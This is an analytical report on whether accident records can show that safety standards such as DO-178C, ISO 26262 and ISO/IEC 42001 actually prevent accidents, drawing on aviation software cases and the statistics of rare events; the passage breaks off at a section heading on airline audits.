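# Can accident records show whether safety standards work? Evidence from aviation, rail, nuclear power and medical devices, and the case of AI

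## Safety standards and the idea of testing them against accident records

A safety standard is a published set of requirements for how people build, check or run a system, meant to keep the system's risk acceptable. These standards cover aircraft, railways, nuclear plants, cars, medical devices and, since 2023, the management of artificial intelligence (AI). Some are compulsory, while others are officially voluntary but hard to avoid, because a regulator accepts them as proof that a product complies with the law or because customers want to see a certificate.

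Industries have relied on safety standards for decades, mostly without a planned test of whether they prevent accidents. Accident records are the natural place to look for evidence. If a standard works, the systems that follow it should have fewer accidents than they would have had without it. That difference is hard to measure, partly because of what standards contain.

### Who writes standards and who judges conformance

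Committees write most safety standards. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, any member body with an interest in a subject may sit on the technical committee that drafts the text. In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards* (1998), the software reliability researchers Norman Fenton and Martin Neil described drafting as a long negotiation among industry, users, consultants and academics who want different things, and gave this as one reason the results are so muddled. *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* (Fusani and Lami, 2014) reports that vendors, service providers and system integrators hold most of the committee seats, academics and consultants hold some, and representatives of end users hold none.

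Aircraft software has one of the oldest standards still in use. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, first published DO-178 in 1981 and its current version, DO-178C, in 2011, according to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. The standard sorts software into five levels by what a failure could do to the aircraft, from Level A (catastrophe) to Level E (no effect), and the level determines which objectives the developer must meet. One objective is to check the software's high-level requirements against those of the wider system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, accepts the standard as one way to comply with its rules. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a developer carries out activities to satisfy each objective, submits a specified set of documents and provides the rest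 of the evidence on request.

The counterpart for cars is ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It has four integrity levels, A to D, with D the most stringent. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) distinguishes three ways of checking conformance: a review examines whether a document gives convincing evidence of safety, an audit compares the process with its objectives, and an assessment determines whether the component itself achieves the standard's objectives.

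ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers the organisation that develops or uses AI. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) contrasts this with examining the details of specific applications. India has adopted the text word for word, so the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) shows what an auditor would look for. The organisation must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, assess its risks against them, keep records and audit itself at planned intervals. An annex lists controls, such as a channel through which people can report harm, and the organisation may leave a control out if it writes down why. Because each organisation sets its own criteria, two companies that accept very different levels of risk can both conform.

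Conformance means that the developer, an auditor or a regulator has judged a standard's requirements to be met. These judgements vary. Fusani and Lami, who worked at an Italian research centre that assesses companies' software processes, saw evaluators interpret the same clauses in their own ways. Fusani and Lami point out that a certificate is a formal statement that documents and test results passed the certifier's mostly qualitative criteria. People easily mistake it for a statement that the product is fit for use.

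### Rules about process and rules about results

A rule about results requires the finished product to have a certain property. For example, it might require a car to stop from 100 km/h within 40 metres, which anyone with a track and a tape measure could check. A rule about process requires developers to do something during development, such as reviewing the requirements for the braking software and recording the review. Checking that rule means reading the paperwork, and even full compliance doesn't show how well the car stops.

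Fenton and Neil found that software standards concentrate on the development process and almost entirely neglect the product, which traditional engineering standards specify. They came across more than 250 software engineering standards, and found no evidence that any of them was effective, meaning that, used properly, it improved the resulting products at a reasonable cost. They were more troubled that the standards were generally worded so that nobody could ever determine whether they were effective.

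Fenton and Neil acknowledge that process rules have succeeded in car manufacturing, where a factory makes identical copies of a well-understood product and a sound process produces sound goods. Most software projects, however, make something new. Fusani and Lami report that some software standards themselves describe a measurable link between process and product as unfeasible. The claim that following process rules will reduce deaths is therefore an assumption, which accident records might test.

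### The unplanned experiment

In May 2014 a small workshop met in Newcastle, England, to discuss how to find out whether safety standards work. Patrick Graydon, then at Mälardalen University in Sweden, and Michael Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center organised it alongside a European conference on dependable computing. According to *AESSCS 2014 deadline extension* (Graydon, 2014), the aim was to plan studies that would give the use of standards a firmer basis in evidence. *A Standard for Standards* (Knight, 2012) had already proposed trying out each standard in a "laboratory" before its final publication.

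Two NASA papers by Graydon and Holloway came out of the workshop, a memorandum (2015) and a shorter paper, both with the main title *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*. Both observe that people accept the risk of safety-critical software because the software conforms to a standard, yet little is known about whether such standards work, or even what working would mean. The shorter paper concludes that developers are running an experiment, because they build the software and only later find out whether the systems that contain it are safe. If nobody collects the data that would show whether the standard works, the experiment is unplanned and unlikely to support a firm conclusion either way.

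Graydon and Holloway were unconvinced by the usual argument that standards work because aviation, the most common example, has followed its standards throughout and has an excellent safety record. Some third factor, such as careful developers, might produce both conformance and safe operation. No one has properly measured the correlation, either. Many systems have not been used enough to show how often very rare events happen, an industry may have worked under several versions of a standard, and there are anecdotes of lenient assessors. They also worried that a standard that suited older systems may be less suitable for more complex, more networked or more autonomous ones.

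They were equally sceptical of a second defence, that standards deal with problems everyone agrees are real. Developers who lose track of which version of the software they tested have a real problem, and a standard should address it. But a standard might address every known problem and still fail, because its remedies are too weak or some important problem is not yet known.

Dewi Daniels, an aviation software specialist who thinks the aircraft standard works, wanted the evidence just as much. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) wrote that DO-178B, the version before the current one, appears to work very well, but that there is no public data on why. Companies that want to cut costs argue for dropping some of its requirements, and an industry that doesn't know why the standard works could drop the one that matters.

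John McDermid, a professor of software safety, was more sceptical. In *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014), he argued that it is infeasible to demonstrate a correlation between standards and accidents. Software safety also depends on the engineers' skill, management, tools and resources, so the effect of the standard would be very difficult to isolate. Standards are also so open to interpretation that the same document leads to different practice in different firms. His case is strong for software that should almost never fail, but it goes too far as a general verdict. Skill and management also affect outcomes in medicine and road safety, and researchers there can sometimes separate one cause from another when the data are good enough. Whether the data are good enough has to be settled separately for each industry.

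Graydon and Holloway largely wanted to obtain such data. It would come from defect logs, bug reports, incident reports and accident reports, matched to the standard and level to which developers had built each system. Private firms hold most of these records and fear that competitors or lawyers will use them. Graydon and Holloway therefore suggested that researchers specify which data would help, that companies state what they have and on what terms they would release it, and that a trusted broker collect the records and pass them on with the names removed. They also wanted standards committees to define what it would mean for each standard to work.

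### Four senses in which a standard may work

The workshop produced four candidate definitions, which differ in the function they assign to the standard and therefore in what evidence would count against it.

A standard may *bound uncertainty*. Conformance cannot guarantee that a system is safe, but it might reduce and limit the doubt about its safety. Each requirement is meant to catch some of the faults, through a review or a test for example, and the certifier decides whether the faults that could remain are tolerable. Graydon and Holloway thought this definition the most relevant to decisions about putting a system into service, but judged that too little is known to say whether any standard meets it. The evidence against a standard would be dangerous faults turning up in conforming systems more often than the limit allows, but standards seldom state a limit. Where a standard has levels,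 McDermid proposed an alternative test: higher levels should leave less uncertainty than lower ones. If software at the strictest level had as many dangerous faults as comparable software at the laxest, the levels would be having no effect.

Or a standard may *address known mistakes*, making developers less likely to make them or more likely to catch them. This is the easiest sense to test. Suppose several systems have responded too slowly in an emergency, and a new edition of the standard adds a requirement about response times. If slow responses are just as common in systems built under the new edition, the requirement has failed. But the test covers only the mistakes on the list, and the list can become outdated. A rule against most backward jumps in a program might have prevented errors when programmers wrote in assembly language, but it makes no sense for most modern languages.

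The third possibility is that a standard *promotes developer competence*. Engineers might pick up better habits by reading the requirements and looking up how to meet them, which would help even if no inspector ever came. A standard might also keep incompetent firms out of the business. Several people at the workshop thought that the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without their standards. Even if that is true, a standard could still promote competence, since the best teams have the least to learn. If ordinary teams made as many errors after working under the standard as before, that would suggest it doesn't teach them much. If weak firms obtained certificates as easily as strong ones, that would suggest it doesn't keep incompetent firms out.

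In the barrier version, a standard protects the public by keeping bad firms out, so it can work without making any single firm safer. In that case, a study that uses accident records to compare each firm with its own past would find no effect, even though the standard was protecting the public.

Last, a standard may *give certifiers leverage*. An assessor who can refuse a certificate can press for a safer design or a better tool, and the wording of the standard hardly matters so long as the assessor can tell a safe system from an unsafe one. There would be reason to doubt that standards work this way if assessors almost never refused anything or asked for changes, and developers did not behave differently in the expectation that they might. There would also be reason for doubt if the changes assessors demanded made no difference to safety. Fusani and Lami noticed that engineers burdened with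 documentation tended to write the documents late, to show to inspectors, when the documents should have guided the work. This suggests that an assessor who reads such documents has leverage over the paperwork rather than the design.

### Correctness and safety

Software is correct if it does what its specification says, and safe if what it does causes no unacceptable harm. If the specification is wrong, software can be correct and still be unsafe.

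Software can meet its requirements and still behave unsafely. When a Lufthansa Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, according to Daniels, the software correctly carried out requirements that specified unsafe behaviour in circumstances nobody had foreseen. He says the same of most of the computer-related incidents in a published compendium on commercial aircraft. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) attributes several aircraft accidents to "mode confusion", in which the software operated as its designers intended but the pilots expected it to do something else.

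DO-178C is mostly about whether software meets its requirements, which it takes as given from a separate safety analysis of the aircraft. ISO 26262 covers more, since one of its parts sets out how to assess hazards, but it deals with the failure of individual components. It would apply to the design of an electronic stability control system, but not to a manufacturer's decision whether to fit one. Graydon and Holloway observe that this decision might matter more for safety.

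Before counting accidents, researchers have to decide which ones count against a standard. An accident like Warsaw is evidence that the aircraft was unsafe, but not that a standard for software correctness failed, so it would be unfair to blame DO-178C for it. If researchers left out all such accidents, the standard would have a clean record on correctness, but the public wants to know about safety. It may be more sensible to judge a combination of standards, such as the software standard and the standard for the safety analysis behind it, because passengers depend on both.

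### The text, its application and the recipe

In a study, "the standard" can mean three things. One is the text, which anybody who can afford a copy can examine for gaps and ambiguities, alone and without access to company secrets. But the text may be a poor guide to how people use it. Many standards let developers substitute better methods, and one British defence standard applies to everything from soldiers' personal equipment to aircraft carriers.

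The standard as applied is how developers and assessors, including lenient assessors, interpret and use the text in real projects. Accident records can provide evidence only about the standard as applied. They reflect every way the standard might affect safety, foreseen or not, but they are also noisy because each firm applies the standard slightly differently.

A study can also test a recipe, Graydon and Holloway's word for the combination of techniques a team uses to meet a standard's requirements. The most common recipe for aircraft software has requirements at several levels of detail, reviews that trace each level to the one above, and tests of larger and larger parts of the program. Results about a recipe apply to some extent to any project that uses it, whatever standard the project follows. But they may miss the effect of certification itself, because a team that expects an outside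 audit may use the same recipe more carefully.

Wiels (2014) notes in *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* that bugs have been found in certified software, so conforming to a standard does not guarantee that software is correct. Wiels could not tell whether the standards' objectives were incomplete or the developers' evidence of meeting them was too weak. Fixing incomplete objectives would require revising the standard, while weak evidence would require stricter inspection. A count of failures does not show which change is needed.

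### The effect, and the data needed to measure it

An accident, for this purpose, is an unintended event that causes death, injury or serious damage. Exposure is the amount of use in which an accident could have happened: flights, train-miles, reactor-years or, for an AI agent that carries out tasks by itself, the number of runs. The accident rate is accidents divided by exposure. The effect of a standard is then

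effect = R(with) − R(without),

where R(with) is the accident rate of the systems that follow the standard, and R(without) is the rate *the same systems* would have had if they had not followed it. A negative number means that the standard prevents accidents. Its size matters as well as its sign, since a study that shows only which of two standards works better cannot tell a regulator whether the improvement is worth the money.

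No one can observe R(without). The systems either followed the standard or they didn't. What a researcher can observe is the rate among other systems, R(others), and the gap between the two groups is a mixture:

R(with) − R(others) = [R(with) − R(without)] + [R(without) − R(others)].

The first bracket is the standard's effect, and the second is the selection effect, a difference between adopters and non-adopters that existed before adoption. If adopters have 2 accidents per million flights and non-adopters have 5, the standard seems to prevent 3. But if the adopters were already more careful and would have had 3 per million without the standard, it prevents 1 and the other 2 are due to the selection effect. Carefulness is a confounder here, a third factor that influences both who adopts the standard and how many accidents they have.

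Four requirements follow from this. The first is a record of who conformed and when, which is needed to sort the accidents into groups. A standard's publication date is not enough, because some systems developed or installed after that date do not have to conform. The FAA circular lets developers with established DO-178B processes keep using them for new projects, on certain conditions, and allows previously approved software in new installations. ISO 26262 exempts systems that were already under development when it was published. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation chooses which of its activities the management system covers, so its name on a certificate does not alone establish whether a given AI product was included.

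The test also needs a *complete count of accidents*, or one that is equally incomplete everywhere. Many official records cover incidents, not just accidents. Incidents are events that meet a reporting scheme's own threshold, whether or not they caused harm, and may include near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. A standard can change the reporting probability, which is the share of real events that reaches the record. The controls in ISO/IEC 42001, for example, include the channel for reporting harm mentioned above. If a firm's true rate falls from 10 events per million uses to 8 after it adopts the standard, but the share that people report rises from 40% to 60%, the recorded rate rises from 4 to 4.8 and an effective standard looks harmful.

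The third need is *exposure*. If accidents and flights both double, the accident rate has not changed, but a list of accidents alone cannot show that. Exposure also limits a study's statistical power, which is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If one accident is expected in every 10 million flights and the records cover only a million flights by adopters, the most likely number of accidents is zero whether or not the standard has halved the risk.

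The last is a *comparison group* that can stand in for R(without). Non-adopters can serve if they resemble the adopters in everything else that affects accidents, but they rarely do. When records reach back before adoption, researchers can use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time among adopters with the change among similar non-adopters. If the adopters' rate fell from 5 to 3 while the non-adopters' fell from 6 to 5, the estimated effect is (3 − 5) − (5 − 6) = −1. This method removes constant differences between the two groups, but it assumes that both would have improved by the same amount without the standard. If a whole industry adopts a standard at once, researchers can only compare the industry with its own past, when the machines, the training and much else were different too.

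## Aviation software: when accidents are too rare to count

Airliners have so few accidents that researchers have almost nothing to compare when judging a standard by its accident record. In other respects, airliners seem the best place to try, because investigators study nearly every serious crash, airlines count their flights, and developers have worked to versions of one software standard for more than forty years.

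### What each level demands

DO-178B came out in December 1992. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) describes the changes its successor, DO-178C, made to the core document as minimal, so for most purposes the two are one standard. The table lists the requirements for the five levels. The objective counts for Levels A to D come from *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014).

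| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | The high-level requirements only |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Spoilers are wing panels that destroy lift after landing. Suppose a program deploys them if the wheels are turning *and* the aircraft is close to the ground. At Level C, the tests must run the line that deploys the spoilers. At Level B, they must also include a case where the combined condition is true and one where it is false. At Level A, they must show that changing each half of the condition can change the result while the other half stays the same.

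DO-178C states that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". The standard therefore provides no failure rate to compare with the accident record.

### The clean record

By 2014, more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and Daniels reported that nobody had attributed any hull loss in passenger service to software failure. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or leaves it not worth repairing. Daniels called this record "a comforting and surprising result", and worried that nobody knew why it had happened.

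The computer scientist John Rushby, whom Daniels quotes, thought the standard's prescriptions were sound and that people followed them conscientiously, but that experience, conservatism and a good safety culture might also be contributing to safety. Outsourcing could erode these even if DO-178 stayed the same. Daniels suspected that pilots also deserved some of the credit. When a unit that supplies air and motion data failed on a Boeing 777 near Perth and upset the aircraft in flight, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. If crews have been keeping failures like that one from causing crashes, counting wrecked aircraft overstates how much the software standard contributes to safety.

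Eight years later the fleet had grown to 27,012 jets, and the claim had narrowed. Daniels and Tudor wrote in 2022 that nobody had ascribed a hull loss in passenger service to DO-178B or DO-178C software *failing to implement its requirements correctly*. The two 737 MAX crashes had happened in the meantime. Daniels and Tudor acknowledge that software contributed to a small number of accidents and in-flight upsets.

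The narrower claim seems to have held up to late 2026, though it depends on what investigators can attribute to software. A 2005 post, on the same archive page as Shape of Code's *The Whitehouse report on adopting memory safety* (2024), describes a search of the US accident database for the word "software". The search returned 44 reports from the previous five and a half years, and none attributed the accident to software. One explanation the post offers is that software was harmless. Another is that programmers find it very hard to reproduce a fault, so investigators may lack the proof needed to identify one.

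A count of hull losses also misses every fault that somebody catches in time. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* reported that in autumn 2026 the FAA was looking into a 737 MAX software fault that could make the automated flight guidance disengage during an aborted landing. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reported that it was one of many bugs that had led US airlines to avoid new versions of the aircraft's flight-management software. Airlines also protect passengers when they turn down a buggy update, so crediting the standard alone for a low accident count overstates its effect.

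Defects are much more common than crashes, so we might learn more from them. Daniels cites Andy German's 2003 analysis of software for the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport. German used static analysis, in which tools inspect code without running it, and found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B software. Even code in the best programming language averaged one anomaly per 250 lines.

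This seems to be only weak evidence against the levels, even though on McDermid's test the stricter level should leave less doubt. Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, and much of the difference is in how thoroughly the software is tested and how independent the checkers are. Neither necessarily changes the number of oddities a static tool finds. Comparing Level A, which has 71 objectives, with Level D, which has 26, would be far more informative. Daniels proposed a similar study, in which one team would verify existing open-source software to Level D and another to Level C, then B, then A, counting the defects found at each stage for the effort spent. There were no public figures on the defect rate of any level.

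### Warsaw, the 737 MAX and the A320 recall

The Lufthansa A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 was slow to deploy its spoilers and thrust reversers because a requirement allowed them to deploy only when both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight. Daniels and Tudor describe a similar accident at São Paulo in 2007, involving an A320 with one of its two reversers out of action. The pilot pulled only the other engine's thrust lever into reverse, but a requirement allowed either reverser to deploy only when both levers were at idle or reverse.

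In both accidents the software did what an unsafe requirement specified, so neither counts against DO-178B. The Warsaw accident should also be excluded because the A320 entered service in 1988, more than four years before DO-178B existed, so its original software was written under an earlier edition of the standard. A researcher who matched accidents to standards by crash date would have wrongly assigned this one to DO-178B.

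The two 737 MAX crashes are harder to dismiss. One aircraft crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and another near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 (Daniels 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*). Both had the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Daniels and Tudor conclude that MCAS met its requirements. When a sensor that measures the wing's angle to the oncoming air failed, MCAS followed those requirements and applied full nose-down trim. In the mailing-list thread *Correctness by Construction*, Daniels suggested that the engineers had considered MCAS activating once but not repeatedly. Another contributor pointed to the US congressional report on the crashes, which found that Boeing had changed the conditions for activation without reassessing the hazards.

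So the requirements were unsafe, and they came from outside DO-178. But the software level, which determines how much of DO-178 applies, also comes from outside. A further reply in *Correctness by Construction* describes how a team might choose Level C because it expects the pilot to recover from a failure, then learn from a trial that the recovery is fragile. The contributor knew of no rule that required anyone to reconsider the safety analysis or the level after such a discovery. A team could therefore meet every objective of the wrong level. The crashes don't weaken the claim about correct implementation, but they are strong evidence against the combination of standards and assessments, including DO-178, under which the aircraft was certified.

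Nobody has yet established publicly whether the software in the 2025 A320-family case broke its requirements. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. This account comes from NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records. The French investigation agency BEA reported in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably happened as control switched between two of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs).

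Airbus's preliminary assessment named the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor. Regulators ordered airlines to act before the next flight. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the European regulator's emergency order, describes the worst case, in which the elevator moves without a command and overloads the airframe. Airlines had to replace version L104 of the software with its predecessor, L103+, or later with another approved version. *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported that around 6,000 aircraft worldwide needed a fix. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that the order covered 2,007 aircraft in the United States, of which about 550 might need the change.

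Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data. Engineers have long known about this problem, and a contributor to the SCSC, a British club for specialists in safety-critical systems, was surprised that it caused trouble so soon after a software update. The contributor suspected that L104 had added a new function, but admitted that this was a guess. If L104 had a requirement to tolerate corrupted data and the code didn't meet it, the case would be a failure of implementation, which DO-178 is meant to prevent. If nobody wrote an adequate requirement, the failure was in the requirements, as at Warsaw. The directives don't specify which edition of the standard L104's developers followed, and the NTSB record lists the investigation as ongoing.

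Whatever the answer, the clean record will stand because the aircraft landed safely, and a tally of hull losses will not reflect a fault that could have broken up an airliner. The NTSB classes the event as an incident, although *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, on the aviation site AeroInside, lists it as an accident.

### What zero accidents can support

How much should a clean record reassure anyone? Suppose that accidents of some kind happen independently of one another, at a constant rate of λ per flight hour. The number of accidents in N hours then follows a Poisson distribution:

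P(k accidents) = e^(−λN) × (λN)^k / k!

For k = 0 this shrinks to e^(−λN). A clean record can't show that λ is zero, but it can rule out high values, because a high rate would probably have produced an accident by now. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λN = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/N.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a million hours without an accident is compatible with any accident rate from zero up to about three per million hours.

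The usual target for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Setting 3/N equal to one in a billion gives N = 3 billion hours without a failure. Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. For the standard's strictest level, the table lists the same 3 billion hours at 95% confidence and 4.6 billion at 99%.

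*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) showed that the target is less strict than it sounds. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it leaves roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a given critical system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Hardly any software has flown the 3 billion hours needed to show that it meets the target of one failure per billion hours. Rushby and colleagues put the A320 series at more than 62 million flights by 2014. If those flights averaged two hours, and no software failure had brought an aircraft down, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 divided by 124 million hours, or about 24 per billion hours. That is 24 times the target, after a quarter of a century of service by one of the world's most common airliners. Pooling the records of all the world's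 jets would still take 37 years to reach 3 billion hours, if 27,000 jets each flew 3,000 hours a year. The result would also be an average across many different programs, so it would not give the failure rate of any one of them.

Daniels and Tudor object to the model itself because software failures don't follow a Poisson process, in which a failure is equally likely in every hour. A program with a 16-bit counter might run correctly 65,535 times and fail on the next run. A program that mishandles leap days could start on 1 March 2016, work for 35,040 hours and fail the following day. Running a million copies for an hour each isn't equivalent to running one copy for a million hours, and the count of hours has to restart after any change to the software.

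These are good objections, and they further weaken the inference from a clean record. They also raise a problem for Daniels and Tudor, who distrust service history as evidence for a particular program, yet conclude from nearly 30 years of service that satisfying DO-178B/C has been "sufficient". If past operation is a poor guide to how the same program will behave in future, it may be no better a guide to how a new program built to the same standard will behave.

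Even a perfect bound on the accident rate under the standard would not show whether the standard works, because the rate without it would still be unknown. The same programmers might have produced an equally clean record if they had been required to meet only half the objectives.

### Seventy accidents

The best possible test of the standard would compare two equal groups of flights, identical except that only one used software built to the standard. If the standard had no effect, each accident would be equally likely to occur in either group. If it halved the accident rate, one accident in three would, on average, occur in the group that used it. Telling these two cases apart would take as many accidents as the number of tosses needed to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads a third of the time.

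With the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, the approximate formula is

n = [1.96 × √(½ × ½) + 0.84 × √(⅓ × ⅔)]² / (½ − ⅓)² ≈ (0.98 + 0.40)² / 0.028 ≈ 68.

Researchers would need about 70 accidents to detect a standard that halved the accident rate. If the standard had no effect, between 27 and 43 of the 70 would fall on the standard's side of the comparison about 96% of the time, so researchers would take 26 or fewer as evidence of a benefit. If it halved the rate, 23 would fall on its side on average, and the count would be 26 or fewer in about four cases out of five. To detect a smaller effect, such as a cut of a fifth, researchers would need about 630 accidents.

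IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) lists 51 accidents among the world's airlines in 38.7 million flights in 2025, eight of them fatal. If the standard halved all accidents, including burst tyres and collisions on the ground, the ideal comparison would take about 17 months. With fatal accidents alone, at eight a year, it would take nearly nine years. A software standard could prevent only a small fraction of all accidents. If software that broke its requirements caused one accident a year, far more than the record shows, the comparison would take 70 years.

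Counting accidents of every kind doesn't help either. Suppose software faults caused 2% of accidents and the standard prevented half of those. Total accidents would fall by 1%. Detecting a difference that small would require about 310,000 accidents, or about 6,000 years' worth at the 2025 rate.

No such comparison exists. Practically every modern airliner carries software developed to some edition of DO-178, so there is no comparison group. IATA sorts accidents by region, engine type and whether the airline has passed IATA's audit, but not by software standard.

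### Why testing cannot make up the difference

Laboratory testing can't produce enough failures to measure very high reliability either. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and one failure is still too few for a decent estimate.

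Butler and Finelli then tried two ways round the problem. The first was to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how a program improves as programmers remove bugs. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability fell from 98% per input with one bug removed to less than 0.1% with six removed. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that reaching the required level would mean removing 23 bugs. Each successive bug causes failures more rarely than the one before, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns, and cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of execution.

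The other way around the problem is redundancy, where separate teams write three versions of a program and the system uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, far more of them failed together than independence would predict. A team could test whether its own versions fail independently, but the joint failures that matter are so rare that the test would take as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli were left with the unattractive choice of accepting a weaker reliability requirement or giving up on measuring reliability by experiment.

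Littlewood and Strigini asked what a reasonable person should believe after seeing a program work perfectly for a while. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing, they derive a simple rule. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of at least t more is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about one chance in a thousand of running for another million. To conclude that a program will typically run for a billion hours before failing, an observer has to watch it run for a billion hours without failure, or start with a strong belief that it is reliable.

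Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much confidence a standard's track record can justify. If a development method has succeeded n times in n attempts, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves one chance in twelve that the eleventh product falls short of the required reliability. That is optimistic, since it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that somebody knows the old ones were reliable enough. Mathematical proofs that a program matches its specification help, but people make errors in proofs, and the formal description of the world that a proof relies on may be wrong. Combining a good method with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, though not dramatically more.

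Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini thought their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the doubt had shifted towards whether the simulator and the program that checks the results were correct. They were disappointed that nobody had systematically collected evidence on whether recommended practices work. They also noticed people using their argument to defend DO-178B, on the grounds that a standard shouldn't require developers to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours when nobody can. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed, because they thought that if the evidence supports only limited confidence in an aircraft's software before it flies, regulators and the public should know how limited.

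### Betting on no faults at all

Rushby and colleagues suggested a way around this problem at the 2014 Newcastle workshop. They pointed out that the work DO-178C requires is mostly reading, reviewing and tracing, not measuring how often software fails. This work can raise confidence that the software has no serious faults, and fault-free software never fails, however long it flies.

Let p be the probability that the software is free of faults that could cause a catastrophe, and let q be the chance that it fails on any one flight if it does have such a fault. The probability of surviving n flights is then

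S(n) = p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)^n.

As n grows, the part that contains q shrinks towards zero, but p does not change. If assessors can justify p = 0.99, the software has at least a 99% chance of running for the whole life of the fleet without failing. A small failure rate does not guarantee a minimum in this way. Software that fails on average once in 100 million flights has only a 37% chance of completing 100 million flights without a failure.

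For the case where the software does have a fault, Rushby and colleagues rely on flights already completed. They don't know q, so they use the value that makes the prediction worst. Even then, if p is above 0.9, the predicted chance of survival stays well above p as long as the number of flights already completed without failure is more than about a tenth of n. A thousand test flights are therefore too few to support a prediction for 100 million flights in service, but they are roughly enough for the first 10,000. If those are completed without failure, they support a prediction for the first 100,000, and five such tenfold steps take the total from 1,000 flights to 100 million. Rushby and colleagues call this bootstrapping, and suggest that it explains how certification already works in practice, since a new type enters service with a few aircraft and the fleet then grows.

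The mathematics is sound, but the result depends entirely on p. Rushby and colleagues proposed two ways to estimate it. One is to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of a flaw those objectives should have caught. The other is to count the systems in service that have never shown such a failure. They concede that both have weaknesses. Certifiers base their opinions partly on the same clean record that needs explaining, and a system with a fault that appears once in 5,000 years looks the same in service as a system with no fault. A firmer basis would be a tested argument for each objective, showing which faults it removes and how often it misses them. Daniels looked for public evidence to support such arguments and found almost none.

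The p also has to refer to faults that could endanger passengers. It can't refer to all defects, because Daniels reckons that even Level A software is "far from defect-free". It also has to cover more than whether the code matches its requirements. The MCAS code apparently did match them, so anyone who had judged it fault-free on that basis would have wrongly predicted that the 737 MAX would fly safely for many years. To predict passenger safety, the evidence has to extend to the requirements and the hazard analysis behind them, but DO-178C takes most of these inputs as given.

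It also has to be renewed with every version. The A320 had been flying for decades when L104 came out, and airlines installed the new version on thousands of aircraft. Failure-free flights with the old software could not show that the changes were safe. A bootstrapping scheme would have started L104 on a small part of the fleet.

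## Airline audits and workplace certificates: do standards make firms safer, or do safer firms adopt them?

Unlike DO-178, airline safety audits leave a large group of non-adopters to compare. Airlines outside the industry's main audit registry operate about a fifth of the world's flights, and in 2025 their accident rate was 2.6 times that of the airlines on it. But nobody assigned airlines to the two groups. They sorted themselves, and the safest ones may have been the most willing to undergo an audit. The gap therefore has two parts:

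observed gap = effect of the standard + selection effect

Accident records show only the total gap in accident rates between airlines that passed the audit and other airlines. In 2025 the rates were 0.98 and 2.55 accidents per million flights, a gap of 1.57. The audit may account for all, some or none of that gap. It could even have done some harm that was hidden by the other advantages of the airlines that passed.

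### The gap between registered and unregistered airlines

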